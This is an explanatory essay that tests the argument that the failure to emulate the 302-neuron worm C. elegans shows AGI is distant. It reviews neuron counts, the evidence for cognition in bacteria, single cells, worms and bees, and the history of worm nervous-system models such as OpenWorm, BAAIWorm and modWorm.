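# The Difficulty of Reproducing Simple Animal Cognition, and What It Implies for Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence

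## What is the argument from simple minds to AGI forecasts?

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of how they connect since 1986, but nobody has turned that map into a faithful working model of the animal. Some writers and researchers argue that if engineers cannot build a worm, they are nowhere near building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

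The writer and musician Claire L. Evans made this argument bluntly in a June 2025 newsletter that looked back on her WIRED feature from that March about OpenWorm, an open-source project to build the worm in software. She wrote that there was "no need to stress" about AGI "if Artificial Worm Intelligence remains such a distant impossibility". She found the thought comforting and hoped it would show how naive people are about imitating life. The line has also circulated without the rest of the newsletter, for instance in HOLO's *Claire L. Evans Is Not Losing Any Sleep over AGI* (2025).

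Evans based her claim on interviews with neuroscientists, all of whom despaired of ever creating a working model of how the worm's neurons drive its behaviour. (She counts 308 neurons; the standard figure is 302.) They likened the work to building a cathedral, because they did not expect to see it finished in their lifetimes. Evans reported that a computer needs ten hours to render one second of a basic mechanical model of the worm inching forward. A complete simulation, down to the molecules, that also let the worm move backward and represented why it moves would take at least ten more years and tens of millions of dollars, by her account, as well as data from up to 200,000 experiments on real worms.

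The 200,000 experiments matter more than the ten hours of computing per simulated second, because the modellers lack data. The simulation runs 36,000 times slower than life, but that figure describes one physics model of a moving body and has little to do with how a nervous system works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, describes a 2024 model called BAAIWorm that uses simpler fluid physics and runs its worm's body in real time. According to the report, ordinary consumer hardware also has enough memory and speed for a worm simulation.

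Some worm scientists are more optimistic. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023), which has thirty-seven authors, argues that biologists now have the tools to record and stimulate every neuron in the worm, and that one automated setup could process about 50,000 worms a year. At that rate, one setup could process 200,000 worms in four years, and laboratories can run several setups at once, so the programme is ambitious but would not take generations. Haspel, Baker and colleagues still agree with the people Evans interviewed that "we cannot yet simulate any entire nervous system".

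In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* (2025), a worm researcher who writes as ccli considers much the same facts and is puzzled rather than comforted. Chatbots were already good enough to use for work, yet after decades of trying, "nobody can build an algorithm that works like a worm". Evans takes this failure as a sign that AGI is far away, whereas ccli finds it strange because AI already seems quite advanced.

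### The argument in steps

Evans was writing a newsletter, not a proof, and her sentence compresses a good deal. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody has reproduced the cognition of simple organisms.
2. Human cognition is far more complex than theirs.
3. Engineers must reproduce what is simpler before they can reproduce what is more complex.
4. So AGI is not near.

The word "cognition" can apply even to a worm, because it covers things like moving towards food, remembering what made the animal sick and choosing what to do next. ccli reports worms doing all of these.

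Several sources support step 1. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) called nematode simulation an open problem, even though its title predicts success. ccli lists attempts going back to about 1997 and considers all of them failures. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models, of worms and of larger animals, on ten dimensions and found none that scored highly on all of them.

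The argument depends mostly on step 3, which needs its own test. Even if step 3 is true, it establishes only the order of events, not their dates. The "not near" in the conclusion comes from neuroscientists' estimates of how long reproducing the worm's cognition will take, so the argument is weaker if that takes ten years and stronger if it takes generations.

### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

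People usually state step 2 in terms of neuron counts. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from the senses or from other cells and passes signals on. A synapse is a junction where one neuron signals to another, typically by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one adult female fruit fly from electron microscope images. Software traced the neurons and detected the synapses, and a large community of researchers and volunteers corrected the tracing. The map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. It shows how many synapses connect one neuron to another, but not how strongly one drives the other in a living fly.

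| Animal | Part of the animal | Neurons | Multiple of the worm's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*, hermaphrodite) | Whole body | 302 | 1 |
| Fruit fly (adult female) | Brain | 139,255 | about 460 |
| Honeybee | Brain | 810,000 to 960,000 | about 2,700 to 3,200 |
| Mouse | Brain | about 70 million | about 230,000 |
| Human | Brain | about 86 billion (range 61 to 99 billion) | about 285 million |

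Only the worm's figure is as exact as it looks in the table, and it leaves out the male, which has about 80 more neurons. For the fly, *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) counted cells instead of tracing them and found about 199,000, over 40 per cent more than the connectome. The honeybee's lower figure, which is for workers, comes from *Arthropod spatial cognition*, and the higher one comes from *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries*. The mouse figure is the one Haspel and colleagues use.

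The well-known figure for humans is uncertain. It comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains, which found an average of 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) examines how precisely four brains can establish an average for everybody. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error multiplies the standard deviation by a factor that depends on the sample size (3.182 for four brains) and divides by the square root of the number of brains. That gives 3.182 × 8.1 ÷ √4, or about 13 billion either way, so the range is 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, found an average of about 67 billion and a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference between the two studies.

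None of this undermines step 2, since even by the lowest human estimate a person has some 200 million times as many neurons as a worm. But neuron counts are a poor measure of cognition. Zanichelli and colleagues note that elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, about three times the human figure. *Arthropod spatial cognition* reports that the cockroach has 1.2 million, more than the honeybee, and describes a wasp with only 215 brain neurons that still have a nucleus, yet insects that small fly, mate and find hosts. Step 2 is better supported by what people can do that worms plainly can't, and hardly anyone disputes it on those grounds.

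### What counts as reproducing a worm

"Reproduce" can mean either simulate or emulate, a distinction Zanichelli and colleagues take from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying whole brains. A simulation matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, however the model works internally. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the system's internal causes at a stated level of detail.

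Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write new entries in the diarist's style, with the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there is none. The diary holds far too little information to determine what was going on in the diarist's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

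Worm modellers face the same bottleneck. Haspel and colleagues point out that many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour, so nobody can infer from a worm's movement alone how its neurons influence one another. A model might reproduce the movement perfectly and still get those influences wrong. The error would show only when somebody silenced a neuron or tested the model in a situation that its builders had not fitted it to.

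Emulation also comes in degrees. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the detail of each neuron and the treatment of chemical signals that alter how neurons respond. They set a minimum for a model to count as an emulation, but stress that meeting it does not make the model accurate. To call an emulation "whole brain", they require it to include at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons. BAAIWorm includes 136 of the worm's 302, about 45 per cent.

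The work needed to emulate a worm depends on the level of detail. Haspel and colleagues want to capture how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, without modeling much of the chemistry inside the cell. Their test of success is still demanding, since a group of, say, a thousand model worms should react to any stimulation as a group of real ones would. Evans's figures of ten years and 200,000 experiments are for a model that goes down to the molecules. A coarser emulation might take less work, if it turned out to be good enough, but nobody yet knows how much detail can be left out.

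People might also mean a third thing, a functional match, which requires much less biology. A machine is a functional match for an animal if it does what the animal does, as well as the animal does it, by any method. This differs from emulation and also from simulation, which has to copy the animal's failings and quirks along with its skills. Laboratory worms, according to ccli, nap for a minute or two in every fifteen. A worm-sized robot that found bacteria just as reliably but never slept would be a bad simulation of a worm, but a good functional match for finding food. Similarly, the diary model's invented childhood ruins it as a stand-in for the author but doesn't matter to somebody who wants help drafting letters.

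### What the conclusion has to be about

An AGI forecast assigns probabilities to the dates when AGI, under a given definition, might arrive. A forecaster might put 20 per cent on AGI arriving within five years, 50 per cent within fifteen, and 10 per cent on its never arriving. The claim that AGI is "not near" becomes a forecast only when someone attaches such numbers to it. If the worm is evidence, it should move probability from earlier dates to later ones, and the interesting question is how much.

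The definition of AGI matters as much as the forecast dates. Some definitions cover only work that a person could do at a computer. Others include physical work, so a robot's clumsiness compared with an animal counts directly against an early date. Both kinds require a machine to match what people can do, regardless of how it does it.

If "reproduction" here means emulation, step 1 is very secure, since even the optimists among worm scientists grant it. But the conclusion that follows is that nobody will soon emulate a human brain, which is a much narrower claim than that AGI is far off. To support the broader claim, step 3 would have to be that no machine can equal people at cognitive tasks, by any method, until somebody has copied a worm's nervous system. That may be true, but it lacks the common-sense appeal of "simple things first".

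Suppose instead that the argument means functional match at every step. The steps then fit together, and the conclusion is about what forecasters are predicting. But the neuroscientists' cathedral remark no longer counts as evidence, because it was about modelling how the worm's own neurons produce its behaviour. Step 1 would need support from comparisons of what machines and simple animals can do. ccli offers some. The essay's complaint is partly about copying, but its author wants an artificial worm to be flexible, autonomous and inventive, and it describes even the most advanced robot displays of 2025 as rigid and choreographed next to a worm thrashing about in freshly dug soil. People can check this claim about performance without knowing anything about synapses.

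Evans might reject the choice. Her newsletter distinguishes engineers, who mimic nature and care more about how a system works than why, from biologists, who find a model nearly useless if it does not fit the living thing. She also warns against conflating the output of AI models with intelligence itself. If she does not count matching outputs as intelligence, then by "AGI" she means something closer to a real mind, and her argument is more consistent than it first looks. But it then has no bearing on forecasts that define AGI by a list of tasks, because a machine could complete the whole list without contradicting her view. The comfort in her argument is harder to defend, because people who stress about AGI mostly worry about what such machines would do, and the list of tasks is the relevant measure of that.

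## How much cognition do simple organisms have?

Judging whether a machine matches a worm or a bee requires knowing what the animal does, and observation alone is not enough to establish that. Experiments repeatedly find structure in behaviour that looked simple, and occasionally fail to find abilities that earlier observers were sure of.

### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims towards food. Biologists call movement up or down a chemical gradient chemotaxis. *E. coli* does this by comparing concentrations over time. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that a swimming bacterium is too small to compare the concentrations at the two ends of its body.

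The cell can only run, which means swimming roughly straight, or tumble, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that an average run lasts about 1 second and covers about 35 micrometres (µm), while an average tumble lasts a tenth of a second. When the food concentration rises during a run, the cell becomes less likely to tumble, so the run lasts longer even though the cell never works out where the food is.

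To see why this is enough, suppose the cell can swim only left or right along a line, with food to the right, and that after a tumble it is equally likely to face either way. It swims at 35 µm a second. Its runs to the left last 1 second on average, as they would with no food nearby. Its runs to the right, where conditions improve, last 1.5 seconds on average (an invented figure; the others come from measurements). The average run therefore covers 52.5 µm to the right or 35 µm to the left, so a pair of runs, one each way, moves the cell 17.5 µm closer to the food. The pair takes 2.7 seconds, including two tumbles. The cell therefore drifts towards the food at 17.5 ÷ 2.7, or about 6.5 µm a second, and covers a millimetre in roughly two and a half minutes. Without the bias, it would take about 17 minutes to wander a typical distance of a millimetre, based on the measured rate at which such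 cells spread out, and half the time it would end up to the left of where it started. Real cells swim in three dimensions and turn by 68 degrees on average when they tumble, so they drift at a different speed, but for the same reason.

A programmer can reproduce the drift in a few lines of code. Ten times a second, the program moves the cell forward and compares the concentration with the last reading. The cell then tumbles with a probability of 1 in 15 if the concentration has risen and 1 in 10 if it has not.

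When food molecules bind to receptors in an *E. coli* cell's membrane, they quickly suppress an enzyme that makes the cell tumble. Two other enzymes more slowly add chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, or remove them, until tumbling returns to its usual rate. Because the tags lag behind changes in food by a few seconds, they record the recent past, and *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes them as the cell's short-term memory. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that the system is sensitive enough to respond when the share of occupied receptors changes by about one part in a thousand.

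How much of this a model needs depends on what the model is for. According to *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics*, one or two differential equations can often describe the signalling that governs the cell's swimming, while the most detailed models of its chemistry use up to 158. The few-line program simulates the drift reasonably well, but it can't predict the effect of deleting one of the tagging enzymes, because it doesn't include any enzymes. This is one of the best-studied sensory systems in biology, yet in 2010 *Chemotactic Response and Adaptation Dynamics in Escherichia coli* still described the way it adapts as poorly understood.

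### Single cells that change their response

*Stentor roeseli* is also a single cell, but a far larger one, shaped like a trumpet and visible to the naked eye. It anchors itself to debris in ponds and draws in food with beating hairs called cilia. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings reported that it changes its response when something irritates it repeatedly. It bends away, then changes the beat of its cilia, then contracts, and finally lets go and swims off.

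Specialists came to disbelieve him, largely because a 1967 replication failed. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, traced the failure to the choice of species. The 1967 team could not get *S. roeseli*, so they used *Stentor coeruleus*, a related species that strongly prefers to swim freely, and it swam away when they irritated it.

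Dexter and his co-workers obtained the right species and squirted plastic beads at it. Jennings's own irritant, carmine powder, rarely worked for them. All 44 cells that let go had contracted first, and 30 of them had also bent or changed the beat of their cilia. In 44 cases a cell both contracted and showed one of these milder responses, and the milder response came first in 40 of them. Few cells went through the whole sequence, so what Jennings made sound like a rule was a tendency.

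He had also missed a pattern in when cells let go. The numbers fit a fair coin toss after each contraction, regardless of how often a cell had contracted before: about half the cells left after the first contraction, half of the remainder after the second, and so on. The experiment has weak points. The researchers timed each squirt by watching the cell, and they set aside no fixed period for observing it undisturbed. But only 10 of 70 cells showed any of the four behaviours before the first squirt, which makes it hard to attribute the sequence to chance.

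None of this is learning in the usual sense, and whether single cells learn is a separate, older debate. Few biologists dispute that they habituate, meaning that they stop responding to a repeated, harmless stimulus. *S. coeruleus* contracts when a tap shakes its dish, but stops contracting after enough taps. Biologists disagree about whether single cells are capable of associative learning, in which an organism learns that one thing predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food.

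*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) re-examines the experiments of Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist who trained the single-celled *Paramecium* in the 1950s. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a dish of them for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third dip she coated it with bacteria, which they eat. After this training, more of them clung to a clean wire than before. Dipping only a clean wire did not have this effect. She later found that the effect could last up to 12 hours.

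Her main critic, Donald Jensen, argued that the cells were attracted by bacteria left in the water near the wire and had not learned anything. Gelber answered that she stirred the dish between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had. Two other researchers then repeated her experiment and got her result, but the effect disappeared when they stirred the dish vigorously before the test. Gershman and colleagues reply that stirring spreads the food everywhere, so the wire no longer predicts it, and that breaking this link weakens conditioning in animals too. They may be right, but leftover bacteria would give the same result, so the stirring test doesn't establish which explanation is correct. Their claim that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning therefore seems a little strong.

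Gershman has since looked for better evidence. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes an experiment in which his group gave *S. coeruleus* a weak tap followed one second later by a strong one, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. Over roughly the first ten pairs, the cells increasingly contracted at the weak tap, and then the response faded. The initial rise would be expected if the weak tap had become a warning. But it counts as association only if it depends on the pairing, since strong taps might also make the cells more responsive in general. The later fade looks like ordinary habituation.

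Nobody knows in any detail how a single cell stores what it learns. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) says that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But the abstract of the study, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), reports that drugs that block the making of new proteins sped up habituation in *Stentor*, the opposite of their effect in animals. *Neurons Are All You Need* (Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues, 2026) goes further and concludes that brains too store long-term memories inside cells. It cites slime moulds, which have no neurons but can stay habituated through a month of dormancy and pass the habituation on when they fuse with an untrained cell. Most neuroscientists think that memories lie in the strengths of synapses. If memories are even partly stored inside cells, a map of synapses leaves out some of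 what an animal has learned.

### What the worm does

The worm *C. elegans* moves up chemical gradients partly the way bacteria do. Jonathan Pierce-Shimomura and colleagues found in 1999 that the worm makes bouts of sharp turns more often when the concentration is falling than when it is rising. It also does several things that no bacterium does.

The worm *C. elegans* habituates, meaning that it backs up when someone taps its dish but backs up less after repeated taps. In 1990, Catharine Rankin and colleagues ruled out fatigue as the explanation by showing that a mild electric shock immediately restored the response. With suitably spaced training, the worms still responded less the next day.

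The worm also learns associations. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. After five trials the researchers removed the food, and for the next five trials normal worms still tended to choose the arm where it had been. Mutants short of dopamine, a signalling chemical, did as well as normal worms while the food was there, but chose the correct arm significantly less often once it was gone. So finding food and remembering where it was are different abilities in the worm. Worms also become less attracted to a smell if they have encountered it without food.

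Worms do not immediately avoid the harmful bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. *Superoxide dismutase SOD-1 modulates C. elegans pathogen avoidance behavior* traces part of this delay, which could be mistaken for a failure to notice the bacterium, to a single taste neuron. Worms without that neuron avoid the bacterium more strongly, so the neuron normally suppresses avoidance. The delay may give the body time to prepare for infection.

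Hunger changes how the worm responds to the same information. Jesse Gray, Joseph Hill and Cornelia Bargmann (2005) described how worms taken off their food first search nearby, reversing and turning sharply, then after about 15 minutes switch to long, straight runs that take them further away. Dipon Ghosh and colleagues (2016) put worms inside a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which draws water out of their bodies, with an attractive food smell outside. Well-fed worms mostly stayed inside, but many more crossed the ring after some hours without food.

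This is a long list for 302 neurons, but it doesn't show that the worm represents much of its surroundings. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a recording of 109 neurons in a worm held still in a tiny chamber. The neurons kept cycling through patterns that match seven kinds of movement, including going forward, reversing and turning. Most of the variation in the worm's neural activity seems to reflect the movements it can make rather than the outside world. A model of the worm would therefore have to reproduce activity that occurs without any input, as well as responses to what the experimenter does.

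### Bees that learn from other bees

Bees have far larger brains and can learn tasks that nothing in their evolution prepared them for. *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Olli Loukola, Clint Perry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which bumblebees earned sugar water by rolling a small ball to the centre of a platform. Of three groups of ten untrained bees, one first watched a trained bee roll the ball, one watched the ball move, pulled by a hidden magnet, and one saw no demonstration. The bees that had watched another bee then succeeded in nearly every trial, those that had seen the ball move on its own in about 80% of trials, and those that had seen no demonstration in about a third.

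During the demonstrations, the experimenters had glued down the nearer two of three balls, so the trained bee always fetched the farthest. When all three were free, the bees that had watched mostly took the nearest, even when it was a different colour, so they had not copied the trained bee's movements. They may have understood the goal, or they may have learned only that a ball in the centre means sugar and then taken the shortest way to get one there. The second explanation assumes less about the bee, and it fits the success of the group that saw only the magnet. Even under that explanation, the bee did something that a fixed routine could not.

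In a later experiment, reported in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that opened only if a bee pushed a blue tab aside and then a red one, with no reward for the first step. Colonies left with the box for up to 24 days never opened it, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the blue tab. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees that had spent time with a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without that extra reward. Wild colonies have no researcher to train a first demonstrator, so the result shows that some bees can learn such a sequence from others, but not that they ordinarily do.

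### Reading too much into small animals, and too little

The standard warning against being impressed by insects is a story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes into the burrow as if to inspect it, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again, and she repeats this every time somebody moves the cricket. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had made one wasp do this forty times. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett later made the story famous among people who study minds, as proof that clever-looking behaviour can be purely mechanical.

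In *The Sphex story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer re-examined the evidence. Fabre had also tried the trick on another colony, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Results were also mixed in later experiments, the last published in 1985, with some wasps repeating themselves many times and others soon stopping. Writers kept retelling the forty repetitions and left out the other results because the short version illustrates the idea of an insect as a machine so well.

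Keijzer's findings rule out the example but not the warning, which better cases support. One is the flatworm, for decades a stock example of a simple animal that learns by association. In the 1950s psychologists reported that flatworms could learn to associate a light with an electric shock, and one of them, James McConnell, later claimed that an untrained flatworm could acquire a memory by eating a trained one. Careful attempts to repeat the memory-transfer work failed. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* now casts doubt on the simpler claim too. It reports that neither the historical light-and-shock methods nor modern ones produced conditioning. The researchers then tried dim ultraviolet light, which suits the animal better, as the signal before a shock. Learning would have increased the flatworms' responses, but across five blocks of training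 the responses of 18 flatworms changed by an average of −0.07 per block (95 per cent confidence interval −0.22 to 0.08). Some other procedure may still work.

Experimenters have both overestimated and underestimated the cognition of simple organisms, and their expectations have contributed a lot to these errors. Sceptics accepted a *Stentor* replication that used the wrong species because it gave the result they expected. Enthusiasts should expect to accept flawed evidence for cognition for the same reason.

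### Whether to call it cognition

Jennings wrote that if amoebas were large enough to meet in everyday life, people would credit them with pleasure, pain and hunger "on precisely the same basis as we attribute these things to the dog". Money (2026) quotes the remark with approval in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution* and thinks recent work on single cells has strengthened Jennings's case. Others have adopted the term "basal cognition", which *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* applies to plants as well as single cells. The abstract of a 2025 talk on *Stentor*, *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, refers more cautiously to behaviours "normally associated with cognition".

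Opponents accept that simple organisms behave this way but deny that it counts as cognition. Jensen objected that Gelber applied ideas developed for higher animals to a creature that finds its food by chance. The philosopher Fred Adams, in *Cognition Wars* (2018), argues that bacteria and plants process information without cognition, which in his view requires states that represent things and that guide behaviour because of what they represent. But the methyl tags in *E. coli* carry information about the past, and that information changes how the cell swims, so critics have to explain why this isn't enough to count as representation. Advocates, in turn, have to explain why the few-line program, which also stores a reading and acts on it, doesn't have cognition too.

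Whether a bacterium's search for food counts as cognition affects the argument about AGI, which starts from the premise that nobody has reproduced the cognition of simple organisms. If it counts, then a short program that a student can write in an afternoon is already a functional match for some simple cognition. Anyone defending the premise in this functional sense has to exclude the bacterium or point to abilities it has that the program lacks. The worm has many more such abilities.

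## Why has no one reproduced the worm's nervous system?

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to copy, because it has few neurons and biologists have named each one and can identify it from worm to worm. Modellers have been trying since the early 1990s, and several of their virtual worms crawl convincingly. But none of the best-known models learns, and nobody has shown that one reacts to an unfamiliar disturbance the way a living worm would.

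### The attempts since 1986

John White and his colleagues in Sydney Brenner's research group published the first connectome in 1986. They sliced worms thinly, photographed the slices under an electron microscope and traced each neuron through the prints with coloured pens, because their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough to do it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the work took 15 years and estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total. The map contained roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between cells. It was a composite of five animals, including one larva and one male. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) describes a major gap in the map's connections for the ventral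 cord, the bundle of neurons that drives crawling.

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of the worm's crawling in 1991. In the late 1990s two teams, one at the University of Oregon and one in Japan, announced more ambitious models based on White's map, but built neither. The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further in 2004. Its simulated worm responded to a virtual poke on the head, though it did little else. Michael Skuhersky, who is working on a worm simulation himself, questions in Asterisk whether this was a true simulation. The Hiroshima team did not know the electrical properties of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm react to a poke as a real one does.

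The engineer Giovanni Idili and Stephen Larson, then a graduate student in neuroscience, had a team working on OpenWorm by early 2011. Volunteers and academics built software to simulate the worm's neurons (c302) and its body and surrounding fluid (Sibernetic). The simulated worm can crawl in a basic way, but signals in the published version run only from the neurons to the body, so it moves without sensing anything. The project also had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, and took the other values from related channels in other species. OpenWorm's *DD002*, a design document for the neural model, still lists a script for quickly checking the worm's movement as "to be created".

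David Dalrymple at MIT started a project called Nemaload, in which he wanted instead to disturb the neurons of living worms many thousands of times with optogenetics, a technique for controlling cells with light, and record what happened. He expected somebody to solve the problem by 2020, but abandoned the project in 2012.

Other groups kept building models from the connectome. *Investigating dynamical properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome through full-network simulations* (Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz, 2013) combined it with model neurons whose activity rises and falls smoothly, since most worm neurons do not seem to fire the all-or-nothing spikes common in other animals. Models of this kind produced rhythms, but because they had no body, nobody could tell what behaviour the rhythms corresponded to.

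BAAIWorm (2024) simulates 136 neurons, a body with 96 muscles, and feedback from the worm's surroundings. The neurons are extremely detailed, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than 2 µm long. The modellers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and derived the settings of the other 131 by grouping them with similar cells. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched recordings, but they did not strictly require each synapse to have the effect expected of its neurotransmitter. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical but does not learn. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) accurately describes BAAIWorm as a model of one sensorimotor circuit.

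The modWorm model covers more of the animal in less detail. In *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025) joined 279 simulated neurons to muscles and a flat, flexible body, and deliberately did not fit the basic version to any behaviour. When they injected a constant current into neurons that biologists associate with crawling, the body moved forward or backward, and well-timed extra stimuli made it turn or retreat. They also pushed the simulated body with travelling waves of force and let the nervous system respond. The resulting postures differed from real worms' by 4.6 per cent going forward and 3.6 per cent going backward, which is within the variation among living worms. Because the outside force supplied the rhythm in that test, the current injections are better evidence of what the simulated nervous system can do.

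Some recent models have a narrower scope and work well. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only about 15 neurons that control the direction of crawling, driven by more than 100 others. It reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forward and backward. In another fitted model, from *Ensemble dynamics and information flow deduction from whole-brain imaging data*, the activity died away unless the researchers added random noise. If real worms are noisy in the same way, nobody will be able to predict exactly when a particular worm will turn. That is a good reason to compare groups of worms, as Haspel and colleagues propose.

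Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model works like the animal. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the worm's connectome to the simulated body of a fruit fly. They randomly wired 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons. They then used reinforcement learning (rewarding good outcomes) to train a separate artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The hybrid walked like a real fly, even though a worm has no legs and its wiring contains no instructions for walking. All the learning took place in the translating network, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome. The same doubt applies to a model that researchers have tuned until it crawls properly, like Hiroshima's.

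### One wiring diagram, several behaviours

Modellers tune their models because a connectome leaves out most of the numbers that a simulation needs. Two neurons are enough to show how much depends on those numbers. Suppose that neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B, and B has one onto A. Measure their activity from its resting level, so that it can be positive or negative. At each time step a neuron keeps a fraction *k* of its own activity and adds the other neuron's activity multiplied by the strength of the synapse:

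new A = *k* × A + *p* × B

new B = *k* × B + *q* × A

Here *q* is the strength of the synapse from A to B, and *p* is the strength of the one from B to A. A synapse excites if its strength is positive and inhibits if it is negative. In this example, A controls the head, which bends one way when A is positive and the other way when A is negative. A touch sets A to 1 while B is at 0.

With *k* = 0.6, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = −0.8, the first step gives A = 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 and B = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The second step gives A = 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28, so the head has swung to the other side. The table continues this calculation and repeats it for three other sets of numbers.

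| *k* | *q* (A to B) | *p* (B to A) | A at steps 0 to 6 | What the head does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1, 0.6, −0.28, −0.94, −0.84, −0.08, 0.75 | Swings from side to side indefinitely, about once every 7 steps |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.07, −0.19, −0.19, −0.13 | Bends, drifts slightly past the middle and comes to rest |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1, 0.6, 0.52, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Stays bent |
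| 0.917 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 1, 0.92, 0.68, 0.33, −0.07, −0.47, −0.78 | Swings indefinitely, about once every 15 steps |

Halving the strength of the synapses stops the rhythm, and the head comes to rest. If the sign of one synapse is then changed from negative to positive, the head stays bent instead, which amounts to a simple memory of the touch. If the sign stays negative but the neurons' activity fades more slowly, the rhythm returns at less than half its original speed. The connectome is the same in all four cases.

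Biologists lack most of these numbers for the real worm. Modellers usually estimate a connection's strength from its number of synapses, but that number doesn't show whether the connection excites or inhibits. Knowing which chemical a neuron releases may not be enough either, because the effect depends on the receiving cell. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, stimulated a neuron called SAADL, which releases acetylcholine, and found that this inhibited a sensory neuron called OLLR. Acetylcholine often excites, but OLLR is a type of neuron that has an inhibitory acetylcholine receptor. The basic version of modWorm treats every acetylcholine synapse as excitatory, so it would get this connection wrong.

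The fraction *k* represents the properties of a neuron's membrane, such as how long it stores charge. For decades, biologists could measure these properties only by patch clamping, or attaching an electrode to a single cell. Skuhersky puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once, and the procedure requires cutting open the worm's tough outer layer and holding the animal still. This is why BAAIWorm's modellers could check their model against only five neurons.

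These numbers also change while the worm is alive. Neuromodulation is chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond, often without a synapse between sender and receiver, so it does not show up in a connectome. In the two-neuron example, a chemical that raised *k* from 0.6 to 0.917 would start a rhythm without changing any connections. The worm makes over 300 neuropeptides, which are short, protein-like signalling molecules, and has about 150 types of receptor for them. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, neurons in a "wireless" connectome published in 2023 have more links through neuropeptides, on average, than through synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that includes neuropeptide signalling.

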